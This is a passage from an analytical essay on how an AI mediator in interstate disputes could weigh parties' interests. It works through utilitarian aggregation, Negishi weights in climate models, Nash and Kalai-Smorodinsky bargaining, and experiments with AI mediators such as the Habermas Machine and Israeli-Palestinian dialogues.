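Caradonna and Raines then prove that a planner who relies only on comparisons made in this unit, treats all parties alike and otherwise follows Arrow's conditions must add the utilities without further weighting. The choice of unit already determines Harsanyi's weights. If one unit of the good adds 2 points on A's original scale and 5 on C's, A's original utility gets a weight of 1/2 and C's gets 1/5.

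This doesn't settle who the parties are. The theorem is about individuals, and "treats all parties alike" weights states equally if a mediator applies it to three states, but by population if the mediator applies it to 150 million people. There may also be no common unit. If two states care only about their share of the same strip of land, any change that pleases one hurts the other, so no unit can pass the first test for both. In other disputes several units pass, and Caradonna and Raines say that the choice between them must rest on economic or moral considerations from outside the theory.

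Money is the obvious candidate because trade ministries already measure gains in it, but an extra dollar matters less to people who have more of them. Economists often represent this by taking a person's utility to be the logarithm of yearly consumption. A 1 percent increase in consumption then adds the same utility for everyone, so percentage increases can serve as a common unit. In dollars, that increase is worth 600 to someone who consumes 60,000 a year and 20 to someone who consumes 2,000. A mediator that adds dollars therefore counts the first gain as 30 times the second, even though both add the same utility.

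The choice of scale can reverse a decision. Caradonna and Raines imagine three households, one twice as rich as each of the others, and two taxes that raise the same revenue from different goods. When each household's loss is expressed in money by a standard method, the losses total 1.55 under the first tax and 1.31 under the second, so the second looks better. When losses are measured as proportional changes in consumption, they total 0.65 and 0.88, so the first looks better. The second tax looks better in money partly because the rich household spends most of its money on the good that the first tax falls on. Caradonna and Raines also show that no common unit could have produced the money figures, so adding them is meaningless.

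Measuring gains in years of healthy life would count a farmer in C and a banker in A equally, and it suits disputes about floods or drinking water. Nearly everyone wants more healthy years, so they pass the first test easily. They pass the second less easily, because a farmer might prefer a treaty that pays out at once to one that protects the soil, then reverse that choice on learning that she has ten more healthy years ahead. The mediator also has to convert electricity, tariffs and national pride into years of life. If it does so by asking what people would pay for an extra year, it brings back the bias of money, because the rich can pay more for the same year.

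A third option, which needs no outside measure, is for the mediator to score each party's worst outcome 0 and its best outcome 1, then add the scores. Economists call this relative utilitarianism. In Caradonna and Raines's terms, its unit is a small shift in probability from the worst outcome to the best. A rule that multiplies gains instead of adding them corresponds to another unit. If no deal counts as each party's worst outcome, Q scores 2.5, R about 2.0 and P 1.65.

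This scale doesn't reflect how much each state has at stake. A state that could lose its capital to a flood has the same range, 1, as a state that could lose a pleasant view. The scores also depend on what else is on the list. Suppose a fourth plan would leave A at 0 and flood both B and C, putting each of them at -95. Nobody would choose it, but adding it makes the differences between P, Q and R a tiny fraction of B's and C's ranges. A's range doesn't change, and P now wins with 2.94 points to 2.5 for Q. Anyone who can add plans to the list can therefore influence the result by adding a disastrous one.

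None of these units is neutral. Percentages of consumption and healthy years come closer than dollars to counting each person equally. The best-to-worst range is the hardest to defend when countries' stakes differ a lot, as they do on the river.

### How climate models weigh countries

Since the 1990s, economists have used computer models that link the economy to the climate to weigh one region's gains against another's. One of the best known is the economist William Nordhaus's RICE, which divides the world into 12 regions, each with its own income, climate damage and costs of cutting emissions. The model searches for the emission cuts that maximise a total in which each region's utility is multiplied by its population and by a welfare weight, and later years count for less.

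If the welfare weights are equal and an extra dollar matters more to the poor, such a model will recommend moving income from rich regions to poor ones until they are level, provided it has some way to move it. Modellers stopped this with Negishi weights. Takashi Negishi, a Japanese economist, had proved in 1960 that a competitive market ends up where it would if someone maximised a weighted sum of everyone's utilities, with each person's weight equal to one divided by their marginal utility, the utility of one more dollar. With logarithmic utility and yearly consumption c, this gives

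u(c) = log c, so marginal utility = 1/c, and weight = 1/(1/c) = c

Each person's weight is proportional to their consumption, so someone who consumes 60,000 dollars a year counts 30 times as much as someone who consumes 2,000. If marginal utility is 1/c, an extra dollar adds c × 1/c = 1 to the total whoever receives it, which amounts to adding dollars again. In RICE marginal utility falls faster, as 1/c^1.5, and the first person would count about 164 times as much as the second. Lang (2025), in *Optimal Carbon Prices in an Unequal World*, calculates that Africa's weight in RICE is roughly one-seventieth of the United States'.

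Stanton objects that these models give human welfare more weight in richer regions, and that most people who use the results don't know this. The models are also inconsistent. They give a dollar less weight in the future, partly because people will be richer then, but they don't give it less weight in a rich region today.

The modellers used Negishi weights partly because they thought huge transfers between regions were politically unrealistic. One group that Stanton quotes feared that without the weights, climate change would be "drowned by the vastly larger problem of underdevelopment". The weights also lead to a single world carbon price, which cuts emissions at the lowest total monetary cost. Nordhaus has presented the method as a way to simulate markets, and has written that the maximisation has no compelling moral force if the existing distribution of income is unacceptable. That is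 a fair defence of using the weights in a forecast, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know what a treaty should say. Readers also easily take a model's "optimal" policy as advice.

A simpler way to avoid unrealistic transfers is to forbid them in the model and keep the weights equal. Budolfson, Anthoff and colleagues did this with the RICE model in *Utilitarian benchmarks for emissions and pledges promote equity, climate and development* (2021). They assumed that a dollar lost by one person matters as much as 2.8 dollars lost by someone twice as rich, allowed each region its own carbon price, and compared the result with a single world price. Under separate prices, rich regions cut emissions much faster and their share of future emissions fell almost to zero, while Africa could keep emitting substantial amounts into the 22nd century. World emissions fell faster and peak warming was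 lower. The three poorest regions did better over the next half century than with no climate policy, whereas a single price left them worse off for decades. A second model, FUND, gave different numbers but the same pattern.

Budolfson and colleagues use equal weights on both sides of their comparison. Lang compares equal weights with Negishi weights, again in RICE and without transfers. Prices are for 2025, in dollars per tonne of carbon dioxide.

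| Weights and prices | Carbon price | Peak warming |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Negishi weights | 25 | 3.00 °C |
| Equal weights, one world price | 29 | 2.93 °C |
| Equal weights, separate prices | US 338, EU 199, China 32, India 10, Africa 5 | 2.60 °C |

With separate prices, total emissions are 21 percent lower under equal weights than under Negishi weights. With one world price, the weights matter much less, and nearly all the difference comes from Africa, which suffers the most climate damage for the size of its economy. When Lang gives Africa the United States' damage function, peak warming returns to 3.00 degrees. So equal weights don't always make policy stricter, but they do here because Africa, the poorest region, would choose one of the highest world prices, 64 dollars, compared with 30 for the United States and 7 for Russia.

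Lang also shows that, under some simplifying assumptions, the Negishi price is the average of the prices regions want, weighted by the size of their economies, while equal weights give roughly the average weighted by population. Lang calls these "one dollar, one vote" and "one person, one vote". The first resembles the GDP half of the IMF's quota formula, but the IMF's members negotiated their formula openly.

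These results come from a model with 12 regions that ignores inequality within each of them, and the world price depends more on the discount rate for future people's welfare than on the regional weights. Lowering that rate from 1.5 percent to 0.1 percent a year raises the Negishi price from 25 dollars to about 100. Still, the comparison shows that designers of an AI mediator should account for what the parties would refuse to sign by removing those deals from the list of options. If they adjust the weights instead, the system will also count poor people for less in every other decision.

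### When states expect different things

Everything so far assumes that the states agree on the facts. Suppose A is 80 percent sure that the river will run high over the next ten years, and C is 80 percent sure that it will run low. Someone proposes a clause under which C gives A fishing rights worth 10 points if the flow is high, and A gives C the same if it is low. Each side loses 1 point to monitoring. Each government expects to gain 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 5 points, so both want to sign. But whether the river runs high or low, one side will gain 9 points and the other will lose 11.

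Philippe Mongin called this kind of agreement spurious unanimity in a paper written in 1997 and published almost unchanged in *Economics and Philosophy* (Mongin 2017). The parties can differ in both tastes and beliefs, and these differences can offset each other so that everyone agrees. Such agreement undermines Harsanyi's theorem, because a mediator with a single forecast can't approve of the clause even though every party prefers it.

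One response is to respect unanimity only when the parties' beliefs agree. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2001) show in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* that the mediator's utility is then a weighted sum of the parties' utilities, and its forecast is a weighted average of their forecasts. If the mediator gives A's and C's forecasts equal weight, it puts the chance of a high flow at 50 percent and expects each side to lose 1 point from the clause. The forecast weights need a separate justification, because having ten times as many people as C doesn't make A's hydrologists ten times as reliable.

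Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, suggest a test that a mediator could use without choosing a forecast. They argue that trade between people with different tastes is fine, since tastes can't be wrong, but that trade between people with incompatible beliefs suggests somebody is mistaken. So a deal needs both unanimous support and at least one forecast that would make every party want to sign if they all held it. The fishing clause fails because A gains only if the chance of a high flow is above 55 percent, while C gains only if it is below 45 percent. Swapping water for market access can pass easily because the two sides want different things.

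Agreement about the facts can mislead as well. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) discusses cases, called "complementary ignorance" in earlier work, in which parties assign the same probability to an event only because each has different private information. A's engineers might know of one crack in an old dam and C's engineers of another, and both might put the risk of failure at 5 percent. If they pooled what they knew, they might both refuse to rely on the dam. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) proves that when beliefs are vague, a variant of the Pareto principle can conflict with respecting people's tastes, even if everyone considers the same range of probabilities plausible.

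Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, takes the opposite approach and accepts the bets. Critch imagines two nations deciding whether to deploy one powerful AI system together instead of racing to build their own. Each has its own goals and its own beliefs, and they want a policy for the AI that is Pareto optimal, so that no other policy looks better to one nation without looking worse to the other. Critch proves that the AI must judge each nation's prospects by that nation's own beliefs, and that each nation's priority over time must be

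starting weight × the probability that nation gave to what the AI has since observed

Each nation is willing to give up influence in situations it considers unlikely in return for more in those it expects, so a nation whose predictions come true gains influence. If both nations have the same beliefs, their relative weights never change, and the result is Harsanyi's sum with fixed weights.

Critch's example is a robot dividing a cake between Alice and Bob, who each value half a cake at 20 and a whole cake at 30. Alice is 90 percent sure that the robot's camera will show the cake with a red tint, and Bob is 90 percent sure that the tint will be green. If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it sees red and to Bob when it sees green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, which no robot with fixed weights can offer both of them. With equal starting weights,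 seeing red makes Alice's weight nine times Bob's, so she gets the whole cake.

On the river, the same rule would harshly penalize C's fishers for their government's forecasting errors. If A gives each year an 80 percent chance of high flow and C gives it 20 percent, each wet year quadruples A's priority relative to C's. After three wet years in a row, an AI that started with equal weights would count A's interests 64 times as much as C's.

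The mathematics is sound, but it describes a bargain that both sides would accept in advance. It doesn't show that bad forecasters deserve less. It also assumes that each nation knows what the other believes and has chosen not to change its mind. Critch points out that Pareto optimality isn't enough by itself, since a policy that serves only one nation can be Pareto optimal. He adds that the theorem doesn't guarantee either nation as much as it would get without a deal. Under a mediator, C could abandon the deal after the second wet year. An adjudicator could hold C to the bet, so it would need clear evidence that C had knowingly agreed to one.

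## Should the mediator start from what each state could get without a deal?

Adding gains requires a common scale, and none of the available ones is neutral. A bargaining rule proposed by the American mathematician John Nash in 1950 doesn't need one. It multiplies each side's gain over its no-deal outcome, measured in that side's own units. The river tables already give gains over no deal, so P scores 6 × 2 × 1 = 12, Q scores 3 × 5 × 4 = 60 and R scores 4 × 3 × 3 = 36. The mediator would propose Q.

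If C's figures were ten times as large, all three products would be ten times as large, and Q would still win. The mediator therefore never has to compare a point in C with a point in A. But this also means that Q would win whether C's gains were vital to its survival or only mildly convenient.

### Why multiply?

Nash listed conditions that a good rule should meet and proved that only one rule meets them all. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, gives them in modern form. The chosen deal must be Pareto optimal. Sides in interchangeable positions must gain equally. The chosen deal must also stay the same if a side measures its gains in different units or if unchosen deals are removed from the list.

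For two sides, the proof starts by choosing units so that having no deal is worth 0 to each side and the deal with the largest product is worth 1 to each. No available deal can then give the two sides more than 2 points in total, because mixing a little of such a deal into the one with the largest product would raise the product. If every deal worth up to 2 points in total were available, the sides would be in interchangeable positions, so a rule that meets the conditions would have to give them 1 point each. Removing the deals that aren't actually available doesn't change that choice.

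The theory assumes a continuous range of deals because one step of the argument mixes them. Two sides can always create such a range by agreeing to a lottery, like a couple who toss a coin to choose between the park and the cinema. Governments can often find a plan in between instead, such as a medium-sized dam. The river example has only three plans, but Nash's rule would still choose Q if the states could mix them in any proportions.

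Multiplying the states' gains conflicts with Harsanyi's theorem, under which the mediator has to add them. Suppose two states both want to host a river commission, and hosting is worth 1 point to each. Choosing one outright gives gains of 1 and 0, so the product is 0. A coin toss gives each state an expected gain of 1/2, so the product is 1/4, and the mediator would prefer the toss to either of its possible results. This violates Harsanyi's conditions, under which the toss's score is the average of its results' scores, and the average of two equal scores can't be higher than either one. Many people would still think the toss is fairer than choosing one state outright.

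Nash meant the rule as a prediction of what rational negotiators would agree on. Ken Binmore, Ariel Rubinstein and Asher Wolinsky supported the prediction in 1986 by showing that two very patient sides who take turns making offers should end up close to Nash's deal. But a rule that predicts the outcome well can still be bad advice for a mediator. In an example from Kıbrıs, the EU and a candidate country negotiate the tariff, between 0 and 1, that the candidate may charge on EU goods. If the EU's gain is 1 − t and the candidate's is t, Nash's rule sets the tariff at 1/2. If the candidate is more averse to risk, so that its gain is √t, the tariff falls to 1/3. The candidate gets less because it is more afraid of ending up with nothing, as poor countries often are.

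### What each side could have hoped for

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proposed a different rule. It measures each side's gain as a share of the most that side could gain from any deal the others would accept. On the river, A could gain at most 6 points, B 5 and C 4. The mediator chooses the plan that makes the smallest share as large as possible.

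| Plan | A's share of its best result (%) | B's | C's | Smallest share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P | 100 | 40 | 25 | 25 |
| Q | 50 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| R | 67 | 60 | 75 | 60 |

R wins. But without P, the most A can get falls to 4 points, Q gives A 75 percent of that, and Q beats R. So a plan that nobody chooses can affect which of the other two wins, which Nash's last condition forbids. Kalai and Smorodinsky would reply that P is relevant, because it shows how much A gives up under Q.

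Kalai and Smorodinsky replaced Nash's last condition with another. If new possibilities open up for one side while the most the others could get stays the same, that side must not end up worse off. Nash's rule can violate this condition. Suppose two states can choose a deal worth 6 points to the first and 4 to the second, a deal worth 10 and 2, or anything in between. Nash's rule picks the deal worth 7 and 3.5. Then an engineer finds a way to give the second state 3 points instead of 2 when the first gets 10. Nash's rule now picks 10 and 3, so the second state loses half a point even though its options have improved. Under Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule, the second state goes from about 3.1 points to 3.4.

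Their choice of R depends on having only three plans. A lottery with a 40 percent chance of P and a 60 percent chance of Q would give every state at least 70 percent of its best result, compared with 60 percent under R.

### One bargainer or 100 million?

Nash's rule treats A and C alike, although A has ten times as many people. Without the condition that interchangeable sides gain equally, a whole family of rules remains, which raise each side's gain to a power before multiplying:

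score = (A's gain)^a × (B's gain)^b × (C's gain)^c

If the exponents are the populations in millions, the scores are enormous, so their logarithms are easier to compare. P gets 100 × ln 6 + 40 × ln 2 + 10 × ln 1, or about 206.9. Q gets 188.1 and R gets 193.6, so P wins.

Kalai's *Nonsymmetric Nash solutions and replications of 2-person bargaining* (1977) gives a reason for such exponents. It shows that, with two sides, the rules with unequal exponents are exactly those you get by replacing each side with some number of copies of itself and applying Nash's equal rule to all the copies. If A is treated as 100 million identical bargainers, its gain appears in the product 100 million times.

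However, people within A, B and C are not identical. If each person in the basin bargained, those who lose under P or Q would veto those plans. Only R would be left, and its product would be 0 because some people in C gain nothing from it. Population exponents reflect how many people each state has, but they treat each person as gaining the national average and remove the veto that a real bargainer would have.

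A stronger argument for them comes from group bargaining. Under Nash's rule, three people who bargain over a sum of money get a third each. If two of them merge into one bargaining unit, the unit gets half, leaving each member with a quarter. Harsanyi pointed out this joint-bargaining paradox in 1977. According to Vidal-Puga (2005), in *The Harsanyi paradox and the "right to talk" in bargaining among coalitions*, the economists Suchan Chae and Paul Heidhues explain that people who merge reduce their several "rights to talk" to one, which helps the outsiders.

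The paradox changes how many points A's people get. As one state, A gets plan Q, which gives each person 3 points. If A split into three states with the same gains, A's gain would enter the product three times, and the scores would be 432 for P, 540 for Q and 576 for R. R would win, and A's people would get 4 points each. If A split into four states, P would win and they would get 6 points each.

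Chae and Heidhues' own rule for bargaining between groups still produces the paradox. It gives each person an exponent of one divided by the size of their group, so the 100 million people of A together count as much as the 10 million of C, and Q wins again. Bergantiños, Casas-Méndez and colleagues prove in *A Focal-Point Solution for Bargaining Problems with Coalition Structure* that five other solutions from the literature lead to the same formula in such problems. They also think the paradox matters less when people can't leave their group, as when countries negotiate over greenhouse gases. That answers the worry that A would break itself up to get a better treaty, but it doesn't explain why someone should get less for living in a large country.

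Vidal-Puga removes the paradox in one example by changing how the proposer is chosen. Each group agrees on a proposal, and a random draw then decides which group's proposal goes to the others for approval. Two of the three players in the example lose by joining forces if every group has the same chance of being drawn, but gain if a group's chance is proportional to its size. On the river, proportional chances would mean putting forward A's draft about 67 percent of the time, B's 27 percent and C's 7 percent.

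Chae and Moulin (2004), in *Bargaining among Groups*, which appeared in a journal in 2010, put both approaches into one family. Their axioms include a consistency condition, which in this field usually means that if some parties take their agreed shares and leave, the rule still gives the rest the same shares. The axioms imply that a group of size n has bargaining power proportional to

n^α

where α is some constant that is not negative. If α is 0, groups count equally, and if α is 1, they count by population. In the example of the three people, merging hurts the pair when α is below 1 and helps it when α is above 1. At exactly 1 it makes no difference, which is the best argument for population exponents, because how people are grouped into states then stops mattering. On the river, Q wins if α is below about 0.76 and P wins if it is higher. Square-root exponents, with α at 0.5, would still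 choose Q.

Other models point to population as well. According to Kurz and colleagues, Annick Laruelle and Federico Valenciano found that delegates who bargain towards unanimity need power proportional to the number of people they represent if nobody is to be at a disadvantage. Real negotiations may not distribute power that way. In Sethi and Yoo's model of treaty ratification, in *Group bargaining*, a group's total share doesn't depend on its size but grows with the majority it requires to ratify a deal. A small state whose parliament needs a two-thirds vote could then get more than a large one that needs only half. Population exponents would therefore correct the results of bargaining rather than reproduce them.

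### When A has an alternative

So far every state gets 0 without a deal. Suppose A discovers that it could build a dam on its own, which would benefit it without changing what B and C get without a deal. A's gain from each plan is then smaller, because the mediator has to subtract what A could get anyway.

| A's no-deal outcome (points per person) | Score for P | Score for Q | Score for R | Chosen plan | What A gets |
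| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 12 | 60 | 36 | Q | 3 |
| 2.5 | 7 | 10 | 13.5 | R | 4 |
| 3.5 | 5 | A refuses | 4.5 | P | 6 |

With 3.5 points guaranteed without a deal, A would turn down Q, which gives it only 3. P then beats R by 5 to 4.5, and Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule also chooses P. A's better alternative to a deal has doubled what it gets, although the three plans are the same and A never builds its own dam.

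A can get the same result by threatening to make the others worse off. Suppose it gains nothing without a deal but can credibly threaten to hold back water, which would leave people in B and C 10 points worse off each. Every plan now saves B and C from that loss, so their gains are 12 and 11 points under P, 15 and 14 under Q, and 13 each under R. Multiplying all three states' gains gives 792 for P, 630 for Q and 676 for R. The threat moves the mediator from Q to P, and A doesn't have to carry it out.

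People seem to exploit such advantages less than theory predicts. In *Characterizing Multiplayer Free-Form Bargaining* (Lu and Stancsics, 2024), three laboratory players divided a surplus however they liked. Players with more bargaining power earned more, but only when they could credibly threaten to leave someone out. Earnings were also much less unequal than a standard theory implied. The experiment is weak evidence about governments, which answer to voters and armies, but it suggests that a mediator who applied the theory strictly could propose harsher terms than people would reach on their own.

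### A limit or a starting point

The usual argument for starting from no-deal outcomes is that ignoring them is useless. Posner and Weisbach (2013), in *International Paretianism*, argue that a climate treaty should leave no state worse off, and that its supporters should give up trying to use it to right past wrongs or redistribute wealth. This rules out nearly all major proposals for a climate treaty. The test is what governments think, since a definition that Bernstein quotes requires states to believe themselves better off "by their lights".

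The argument from consent is a good reason not to propose Q when A can get 3.5 points alone, but it isn't a reason to prefer P to R, since every state gains from both. A mediator can use the no-deal outcome as a limit, to exclude deals that some state would refuse, or as a starting point for measuring each state's gains. Consent supports only the first use. If the mediator excludes Q but keeps the original scores for the other deals, R beats P by 36 to 12, and A still gets 4 points, more than it could get alone.

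Vohra and Ray (2025), in *Nash Bargaining in Coalitional Games*, make a similar distinction. They subtract what each individual would get without an agreement but treat what coalitions could get as a limit on the choice. Using a single state's fallback as a limit goes further than they do, but negotiation theory gives it some support. Binmore, Avner Shaked and John Sutton argued in the 1980s that if a side can get its alternative only by leaving the talks for good, the alternative should matter only when it is better than what the side would get by staying. A could threaten to walk out unless it gets P, but if B and C insist on R, they would have some reason to doubt the threat, because A would get half a point per person less by walking out than by accepting R.

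When a rule adds gains, no-deal outcomes automatically serve only as limits on which plans states will accept. Subtracting 3.5 from A's gain lowers every plan's total by the same amount, so it can't change their order. Once Q is ruled out, R has the highest sum of national averages, and P still has the highest population-weighted sum. A mediator that adds gains therefore rewards A for its alternative only if A would otherwise refuse the plan.

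But half a point is a small margin. If A's government slightly underestimates R, or expects a hard fight over ratification, it may reject a plan that would benefit its people. A mediator unsure of the estimates might reasonably prefer a plan that gives A more.

### Fairer baselines

Even as a limit, the no-deal outcome can reward past wrongs. If A seized a reservoir from C fifty years ago, A keeps it when the talks fail, so C has to give something up to get any of its water back. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls made a related objection to the philosopher Richard Braithwaite, who had used bargaining theory to divide the evenings between a pianist and a trumpeter who disturbed each other. The trumpeter got more evenings because he preferred both of them playing at once to silence. Rawls objected that the theory lacked a morally acceptable starting point.

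International law excludes some starting points. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties voids any treaty obtained by threatening or using force in violation of the UN Charter. That would cover a threat to bomb C's dams. The convention has no such rule for economic pressure, and holding back water falls somewhere between force and economic pressure.

A mediator could instead start from what each state is legally entitled to, but states disagree about that too. Houba, van der Laan and Zeng (2014), in *Asymmetric Nash Solutions in the River Sharing Problem*, build two old doctrines of water law into weighted versions of Nash's rule. Under absolute territorial sovereignty, a state may use all the water on its territory. Under unlimited territorial integrity, a state may insist on the natural flow from upstream. Suppose a river runs through states A, B and C in that order, and 60 units of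 its water originate in A, 30 in B and 10 in C. Under the first doctrine, the states could claim 60, 30 and 10 units. Under one reading of the second, they could claim 60, 90 and 100, a total of 250 units when the river carries only 100. Houba and colleagues treat such claims as aspirations, because no outcome could satisfy them all.

The UN's 1997 convention on shared rivers sets a standard of "equitable and reasonable" use and lists factors such as the population that depends on the water, without giving them fixed weights. Negotiators often avoid the doctrines. Aaron Wolf, a geographer who compared 145 water treaties in 1999, found that talks tended to move from rights to needs, such as irrigation. Needs are easier to measure, and a government can accept a deal based on them without admitting that its legal theory was wrong.

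A fair baseline can also make an agreement less likely. Suppose the law entitles people in B to 1 point each and people in C to 2, and that each person in A loses 2 points as a result. Measured from this baseline, P leaves C short of its entitlement, Q scores 5 × 4 × 2 = 40 and R scores 6 × 2 × 1 = 12, so the mediator would propose Q. But if A can ignore the law and get 3.5 points alone, it will probably refuse, and B and C will get nothing.

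Pressure from other governments might still persuade A to sign Q. If R is sure to be accepted, and B and C get 0 when Q fails, then proposing Q is better on average than proposing R for people in B only if A accepts Q more than 60 percent of the time, and for people in C only above 75 percent. The mediator can avoid this risk by using both baselines as limits. R is the only plan that gives A more than it could take alone and gives B and C at least what they are legally entitled to. In other disputes there may be no plan that meets both limits, and the mediator then has to choose between a deal that gives someone less than they are entitled to and a fair proposal that may fail.

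An adjudicator has more freedom than a mediator. If A has accepted a court's authority and will obey its rulings, it can no longer take the 3.5 points it could get by ignoring the law. Without a deal, each state would then get its legal entitlement, so A would sign Q.

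## What have experiments with AI mediators found?

A mediator that knows what every side wants can use bargaining theory to choose which deal to propose. Researchers have tested language models on the messier parts of the job, such as finding out what people want, drafting something they can all accept and calming them down when they are angry. Most participants were British or American volunteers who discussed public policy or bargained over small sums, though one project brought together Israelis and Palestinians during a war. None of these researchers set out to compare ways of weighing countries' interests. But a system that combines several people's wishes into one proposal has to weigh them somehow, and the weights can usually be found in its voting rule or in how the researchers scored success.

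### An election among drafts

The best-known system is the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought that people reasoning together under ideal conditions would come to agree. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments with 5,734 adults in the United Kingdom. Small groups, usually of five, considered questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Members didn't talk to each other. Each wrote a short opinion in private, and the machine drafted a statement for the whole group.

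The system picks the statement by simulating an election. One language model reads the opinions and writes many candidate statements. A second model predicts how each member would rank the candidates, given that member's opinion. The system then combines the predicted rankings with a voting rule such as the Schulze method, under which a candidate that beats every other one head to head wins. If the results go in a circle, the method resolves this by giving less weight to narrow victories. The members then rank the best candidates themselves, criticise the winner in private, and rank a revised set that takes their criticism into account.

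This rule counts every participant once and ignores how strongly anyone feels. An earlier version predicted how much each person would like each statement and combined those scores, either weighting everyone's equally or counting only the most dissatisfied person's. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), a review by several of the machine's designers, objects that using such scores assumes strength of feeling can be compared between people, and that people could gain influence by exaggerating. Rankings avoid the first problem and reduce the second, but they are subject to the limits that Arrow proved.

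Counting every participant once could weight states equally or by population, depending on who takes part. In the river example, the same software would choose Q if three delegates ranked the plans by their national averages, and P if all 150 million people ranked them by their own gains.

To compare the machine with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and made one member of each group the mediator. These mediators received some training and a bonus for statements the others preferred. Participants chose the machine's statement over the human's 56 percent of the time. The machine's statements were somewhat longer, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. This is a modest lead over amateurs, and it applies only to first drafts because the human mediators never got a round of criticism.

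Criticism did improve the machine's statements. In three other sets of groups, people preferred its revised statement to its first one 64 to 68 percent of the time. They might have preferred the revised statement only because it came last, so the researchers ran another test with 245 people, in which some of the revised statements came from a version of the machine that hadn't seen the criticism. People ranked the statements that used the criticism higher. Groups also ended up less divided than they began, which didn't happen when people exchanged opinions without a mediator.

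### How much the minority counted

Suppose four members of a group of five support a lower voting age and one opposes it. A statement that reflected opinions in proportion to their numbers would give the opponent about a fifth of the weight. The researchers compared the wording of the statements with the wording of each camp's opinions and found that the machine's first drafts were roughly proportional. The statements it wrote after the round of criticism gave minorities more than their share of the weight.

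The voting rule gives minorities no extra weight, so the extra weight must have come from another part of the process. Perhaps people who disagree with a draft write more criticism that a model can use. Anyone who wants to know how an AI mediator weighs its parties has to examine the texts it produces as well as its voting rule. The extra weight had limited effect on opinions, since support for the majority's position still rose during the discussions. Outside raters saw no significant difference between the machine's statements and the human mediators' in whether they included the minority view.

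The researchers removed parts of the system one at a time and found that the simulated election contributed most to the statements' popularity. In their review, Tessler and colleagues describe the voting rule as something designers can adjust, for example to amplify minorities. Critics think such choices need more justification than they usually get. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) cites Palomo Hernández's argument that a system's optimisation targets, training data and aggregation method all reflect a view of what deliberation is for. It also cites Volpe's objection that Habermas himself never said deliberation should aim at consensus. Aiming at agreement is easier to justify in mediation between states, because the parties enter it to reach one.

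Equal votes also give equal influence only if the second model predicts everyone's rankings equally well. The review warns that language models may do worse for people who write in non-standard English or other languages. If the model predicted the rankings of A's delegates better than those of C's, C would still have a full vote, but the system would often cast it wrongly.

The same team repeated its main results in an online citizens' assembly whose members matched the British population. For larger gatherings, the review suggests seating 1,000 people at 100 virtual tables of ten, finding a common statement at each table, merging the tables' statements in clusters of ten, and then merging the clusters' statements. This seems fair enough when the tables are the same size, but the problem Penrose studied would return if the tables were countries of different sizes.

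### Three sides in a war

The project closest to a dispute between two nations involved Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders. In *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*, Konya, Thorburn and colleagues (2025) describe the online dialogues they ran with the Alliance for Middle East Peace, a network of civil-society groups, from April to July 2024, during the war in Gaza. About 100 people took part in separate dialogues for each side, and about 120 in a joint dialogue afterwards.

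Participants answered open questions anonymously on Remesh, in Hebrew, Arabic or English, and voted on one another's answers. Nobody could read every answer, so software estimated the missing votes and picked out answers that seemed to have support on every side. A GPT-4 model condensed these into short statements, and Israeli and Palestinian reviewers checked the wording. Everyone then voted on the final statements, with no estimated votes.

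The sides had different numbers of participants, and the organisers didn't want to turn people away to make them equal. They used a score that doesn't depend on the numbers:

score of a statement = the lowest share of people who agree with it on any side

Suppose 95 percent of people on two sides and 60 percent on the third agree with one statement, while 75 percent on every side agree with another. The first has the higher average, 83 percent, but the second wins because its lowest agreement on any side is 75 percent, compared with 60 for the first. Strong support on two sides can't make up for weaker support on the third, so the rule gives each side something close to a veto.

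Participants also ranked the statements by preference, and the researchers counted these rankings in two ways. On points, a statement gets 1 for each first place, 1/2 for each second, 1/3 for each third and so on, averaged within each side and then across the sides. In the elimination count, the statement with the fewest first places drops out in each round, again with every side counting equally. These were the joint demands to world leaders:

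| Demand | Lowest agreement on any side (%) | Average points | Place in elimination count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Immediate ceasefire and release of all hostages | 92 | 0.88 | 1 |
| Recognise both sides' trauma | 90 | 0.27 | 2 |
| International fund for a comprehensive solution | 93 | 0.33 | 3 |
| Include civil society in peacebuilding talks | 94 | 0.29 | 4 |
| Global coalition to help rebuild Gaza | 93 | 0.31 | 5 |

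The ceasefire and the release of hostages clearly came first. Recognition of trauma came second in the elimination count but last on points, although both methods treat the sides equally. A mediator that gives every side equal weight therefore still has to choose a counting method.

Five statements addressed to people in the region also passed. At least 96 percent of every side agreed that both peoples have a right to self-determination. At least 84 percent of every side supported the least popular statement, a call to end the occupation and settlement expansion.

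These figures are high partly because the participants had chosen to work for peace. Konya and colleagues say the results don't represent Israelis or Palestinians in general. They had no comparison group and published only selected results. They also point out that people agree more easily on vague statements than on specific ones. For example, people can support an international fund before anyone has said who will pay for it.

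People did much of the mediating. After the first dialogue, Israeli participants had said that the other side must not justify the attack of 7 October 2023. When Israeli and Palestinian organisers discussed this, some worried that it would forbid talking about why the attack happened. The group distinguished justifying the attack, which meant calling it morally right, from explaining its causes, and participants could use the distinction in later conversations. The language model mainly saved time, condensing the answers in hours when a committee might have taken months.

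### What counts as a side?

The organisers also chose to treat Palestinian citizens of Israel as a third side, alongside Israeli Jews and Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza, because these citizens may not fully identify with either of the other groups. Each side therefore had a third of the weight in the averages, whereas sorting people by citizenship or by nationality would have produced two sides with half the weight each. There was a good reason for using three sides, but the choice affected the weights in the same way as splitting a state does in the General Assembly. An extra side also makes the agreement test harder to pass, since it can lower a statement's score but never raise it.

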